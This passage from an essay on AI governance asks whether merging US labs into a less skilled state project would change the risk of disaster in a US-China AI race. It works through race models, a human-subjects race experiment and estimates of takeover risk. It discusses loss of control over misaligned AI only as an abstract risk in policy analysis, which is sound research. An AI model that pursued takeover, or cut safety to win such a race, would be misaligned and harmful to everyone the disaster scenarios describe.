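Even if a state project is slower, the delay may reduce the American lead over China. Suppose the American labs would reach dangerous capability in four years and China in five. Merging the labs saves a year by pooling their computing power, but bureaucracy delays the project by a year and a half. It then takes four and a half years, and the lead shrinks from twelve months to six. If China merges its own companies in response and gains six months, no lead is left.

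In this example, safety researchers everywhere would get six more months, but the United States would lose the year in which it could have paused just before the most dangerous stage. Forethought considers safety work especially valuable between human-level and superintelligent AI, when researchers can study systems close to the dangerous ones. Six months of bureaucratic delay early on is probably worth less than a deliberate six-month pause at that point.

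Forethought says China could also respond by trying harder to steal the weights or by blockading Taiwan, whose factories make most of the world's advanced AI chips. Forethought also expects politics to make a pause harder. A government that has told the public it created the project to beat China may find it difficult to stop, even with a comfortable lead.

In *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, a RAND paper, Root (2026) considers a more hostile response. He first models the US-China race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by acting selfishly whatever the other does. Cooperation would bring the most economic growth, but in the dominant equilibrium the two countries sabotage each other. Sabotage would slow a state project without making its staff more skilled, and a weak team might mistake the damage for its own errors.

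Replacing the labs would also remove some pressure to be safe. Competing labs have reasons to look for flaws in each other's systems and to publish safety research that makes them look responsible. If a merger ended that competition, adequate safety methods might arrive later, and q could rise even if the project was slow. The government could instead regulate the labs to reduce racing, so today's unregulated race isn't the only alternative to a merger.

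Forethought tentatively thinks a merger wouldn't reduce the risk of an AI takeover by much and would probably be harmful overall, mainly because it would concentrate power. Forethought puts the chance of doom from misalignment below 10%. Someone with a much higher estimate would care more about how a merger would affect speed and alignment, and might reach a different conclusion.

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) gives more support to merging. In its model, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Splitting the same resources among more firms makes each firm put a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to end in doom.

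Giving each firm more resources always makes AGI arrive sooner, much as extra builders raise q. How those resources affect the chance of doom once AGI arrives (the closest equivalent to m) depends on the number of competitors. According to UChicago Harris (2026), where two of the three economists work, extra resources can make development safer when there are few firms, because the firms can then work on safety alongside capability, but they increase the danger when many firms compete. Staff are one of a firm's main resources, so a staff shortage might do more harm in a single national project than in one of many competing projects.

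The economists also think a government project could help by joining the race, if it put safety ahead of speed and so encouraged private firms to be more careful. An incompetent project probably wouldn't have this effect, because firms in the model slow down when a competitor credibly commits to safety, and being slow through bad management isn't such a commitment.

### A race with one rival

When a state project has a rival, lower competence can change how carefully both sides behave. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) shows this with a simple model. Each team has a capability c, which measures how quickly it can build powerful AI, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions take time, so a team's score is c − s. The team with the higher score builds the AI first. It then succeeds with probability s and causes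 a disaster for everyone with probability 1 − s.

Winning safely is worth 1 to a team, and a disaster is worth 0. If a rival wins safely, the team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, meaning how much worse the team finds a rival's victory than its own. At e = 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it finds a rival's victory as bad as a disaster.

If both teams know each other's capabilities, the more capable team always wins, and its safety in equilibrium is

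winner's safety = lead ÷ enmity (but never more than 1)

In an equilibrium, neither team can gain by changing its own choice alone. If the leader is 0.2 ahead and enmity is 0.8, the leader's equilibrium safety level is 0.2 ÷ 0.8 = 0.25, and the race ends in disaster 75% of the time.

The leader chooses this low level of safety so that the laggard, the team that is behind, has no reason to try to overtake. If the leader wins with a safety of 0.25, the laggard gets 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05. To overtake, the laggard would have to cut its own safety to just under 0.05, so it would get no more than it does by losing. If the leader chose 0.30 instead, the laggard could overtake with a safety just under 0.10, which would be better than the 0.06 it would get by losing.

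Doubling the lead from 0.2 to 0.4 doubles the leader's safety to 0.5 and cuts the chance of disaster from 75% to 50%. The effect of incompetence therefore depends on which side is incompetent. If an American state project replaces the labs and loses half of a 0.4 lead, the chance of disaster rises from 50% to 75%. If the trailing side runs its project badly, the gap widens and the leader can be more careful.

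Lower enmity, like a larger lead, reduces the chance of disaster. In *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) add a promise by the winner to give away part of its winnings. If the winner gives half to causes that both sides value as much as their own victory, the effective enmity in the example falls from 0.8 to 0.4, and the chance of disaster falls from 75% to 50% with no change in the lead. But they acknowledge that the winner might become powerful enough to break its promise.

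Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman treat capability as speed and assume that every team achieves the level of safety it chooses by giving up speed. A team short of alignment experts would get less safety for the same loss of speed. Suppose we add to their model that the leader achieves only half the safety level it chooses, while the laggard achieves all of it. With the original lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.8, the leader chooses a level of 0.22 but achieves only 0.11, so the probability of disaster is 89%. The leader can also give up less speed for safety than before, because the laggard gains little by letting a team win that will probably cause a disaster.

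The model can also vary the number of teams and how much they know about each other's capabilities. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, enmity is 0.8, and every team knows the others' capabilities, Armstrong and colleagues' formulas give an average chance of disaster of 59% with two teams and 79% with five. This is an argument for merging labs, provided that the merger doesn't waste the lead.

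When each of two teams knows only its own capability, the average rises to 63%. If neither knows even that, it falls to 38%. A classified project would know its own strength and hide it from its rival, which is the most dangerous of the three arrangements at this level of enmity. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) likewise finds that private knowledge is usually more dangerous than public knowledge, except in a very decisive race, where a small lead makes victory much more likely. States compete less when they learn they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn they are close.

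### When does a laggard give up?

A weak state might decide that a risky attempt to catch up isn't worth it. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up, but a very hostile laggard that is fairly close gambles for an advantage by cutting corners. The danger is again greatest at a middling level of competence, where a state has a chance of winning only if it takes risks.

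If an American project lost its lead, China would therefore be closer behind, and if the two countries were hostile enough, China could also become willing to gamble instead of waiting.

The models give different results when the laggard catches up completely. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, catching up reduces the shared risk from a hostile laggard, presumably because a state that has caught up has less need to gamble. In Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's equation, a lead of zero means no safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also find that the temptation to race is strongest when two states are almost level.

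Their preprint, which has not been peer reviewed, models states choosing between pausing, which carries no risk of catastrophe, and racing, which carries a 15% risk. The choice depends mainly on how far apart the states are and how bad each thinks a catastrophe would be. Both pause if both fear it enough, and both race if neither does. In some cases between these, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause too.

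Roussel and colleagues also describe an outcome they call "Subversion", in which the leader pauses because it fears a catastrophe and expects to win anyway. The laggard races because it sees a chance to overtake. A slow laggard helps here, because the leader can pause for longer before it loses its lead.

*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) gives followers a similar role. In its model, two firms continually adjust their speed while safety methods improve at a fixed rate. Whenever the more advanced firm is ahead of what the safety methods can handle, a disaster can happen that permanently ends both firms' profits.

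Fudenberg and Koh focus on two patterns of behavior. In the "racing" pattern, both firms always go at full speed. In the "pacing" pattern, the leader may stop to let safety methods or its rival catch up, and firms that are level with each other and with the safety methods advance only as fast as those methods. A firm that is behind races in both patterns by definition; they don't show that a follower must race in every equilibrium.

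A follower that hopes for restraint still has a reason to race, because slowing down would make the leader less willing to wait for it. A follower slowed by incompetence might also make the leader less willing to wait, but Fudenberg and Koh don't study this case because they assume both firms have the same top speed.

Whether pacing can last depends on how fast safety research moves. In one example using the model's equations, a firm's own progress affects its profits twice as strongly as its rival's progress does, and whenever capability is ahead of safety methods, there is a constant disaster rate of 0.45 a year, or about a 36% chance in a year. If safety methods improve half as fast as a racing firm's capability, racing is an equilibrium and lasting pacing isn't. If they improve 80% as fast, lasting pacing is an equilibrium and racing isn't. Alignment researchers who speed up safety methods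 could therefore change how fast the leading firms choose to go, as well as how likely they are to lose control. However, the model treats the rate of safety progress as fixed, so neither firm can raise it by hiring.

Secrecy makes pacing harder. If a firm can hide a new model for some time before deploying it, it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. Fudenberg and Koh find that, at intermediate levels of risk, pacing survives only if this time is short enough. A classified state project could keep a model hidden for much longer.

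In their model, only the most advanced firm creates danger and the same safety methods protect everyone, so a follower can't cause a disaster on its own. In reality, a technically weak state could lose control of an AI system that a skilled lab would handle safely. Its distance from the frontier is reassuring only while the systems it can build or acquire are harmless no matter who runs them.

### What people did in an experimental race

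Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) report the most direct experimental test in *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*. They recruited people online and paired them to play companies developing a technology. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them forward one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more. After five rounds, each further round had a 20% chance of being the last.

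The player who was ahead at the end won a prize, but a player who had won or tied could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback grew with the share of Unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. The main analysis covers 338 participants.

Neither of the researchers' two main preregistered predictions came true. Players chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 90% as when it was 60%, and those who had been more willing to gamble in an earlier task weren't significantly more likely to choose it.

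The finding in the title comes from exploratory analysis, which the researchers planned only after seeing these results. In rounds after both players had chosen Safe, players chose Unsafe more often when they were behind. This association was statistically significant in one of the two full versions of the analysis (p = 0.048) but not in the other (p = 0.113). The versions differ only in whether they account for each player's first choice. In rounds after a player had chosen Unsafe, the estimated association reverses. The evidence is therefore much weaker than the title implies.

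The opponent's behavior was a better predictor. Players who had just chosen Safe had nearly double the odds of switching to Unsafe if their opponent had just chosen Unsafe. This difference was clearly significant in both versions. These are still associations, since earlier rounds influenced both players' choices.

Even a clear effect of falling behind would have been weak evidence about incompetence. Everyone moved at the same speed for a given choice, so players fell behind only by choosing Safe more often than their opponents, not because they lacked skill. A better experiment would slow down a randomly chosen player and test whether that player took more risks. The danger would also have to threaten both players, as in the race models, because a setback in the actual experiment harmed only the player who suffered it.

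### Do the models fit states?

The assumption that a disaster harms everyone is fairly realistic for states if the disaster is a loss of control over very powerful AI. It is much less realistic for smaller accidents, because a government might recover from one while its rival gained an advantage.

The high chances of disaster in the two-team example depend on an enmity of 0.8, which may be too high for most states. Enmity is the difference in value between winning and losing, divided by the difference in value between winning and disaster. A state that values victory at 1, defeat at 0 and disaster at −4 has an enmity of 1 ÷ 5, or 0.2. At that enmity, a leader with a lead of 0.2 could choose complete safety. A state with an enmity of 0.8 values disaster at −0.25 on the same scale, so it considers a disaster such as human extinction not much worse than losing to its rival.

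Some leaders might feel that way about a hated enemy, but Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, argue that states that put their survival first should not want to race. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, racing to build it also raises the risks of great-power war and of losing control of the technology. They call this a trust dilemma, in which both sides prefer mutual restraint but each fears that the other will cheat. In Root's prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a state has no reason to hold back even if it can trust its rival.

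If Katzke and Futerman are right, a state also needs technical experts to check whether its rival is holding back and to persuade the rival that it is holding back too. An incompetent government might be slow and still look threatening, because neither side could tell its failures from a secret program.

States also know much less about each other than most of these models assume. In a race with China, American leaders would react to the lead they believed they had. If their own project was failing unnoticed, they might not be frightened into cutting corners until a rival's success became public.

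States also compete differently from firms. A government can shut down its domestic competitors, steal weights or sign a treaty, and it may keep a project going for years after a company would have run out of money. Fudenberg and Koh think their results might also apply to the United States and China, but the players they model care only about profits. Decisions inside a state project would also involve officials, contractors and scientists who want different things. None of the models allows for a team that lacks alignment skill.

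Lack of skill could also affect the decision to race, because leaders need someone to tell them how large the risk is. Suppose a government thinks a catastrophe would be ten times as bad as a safe victory would be good, and counts a safe defeat as zero. If its experts estimate a 15% chance of catastrophe, racing is worth 0.85 − 1.5 = −0.65 even if the government is certain to win, so it should prefer to lose safely. If it has no experts and its officials guess 5%, racing to a certain win seems to be worth 0.95 − 0.5 = 0.45, so it races. The officials could also guess too high and stop when they didn't need to. But people who want the project to continue have a reason to give them a low number, and the government may have nobody who can show that it is wrong.
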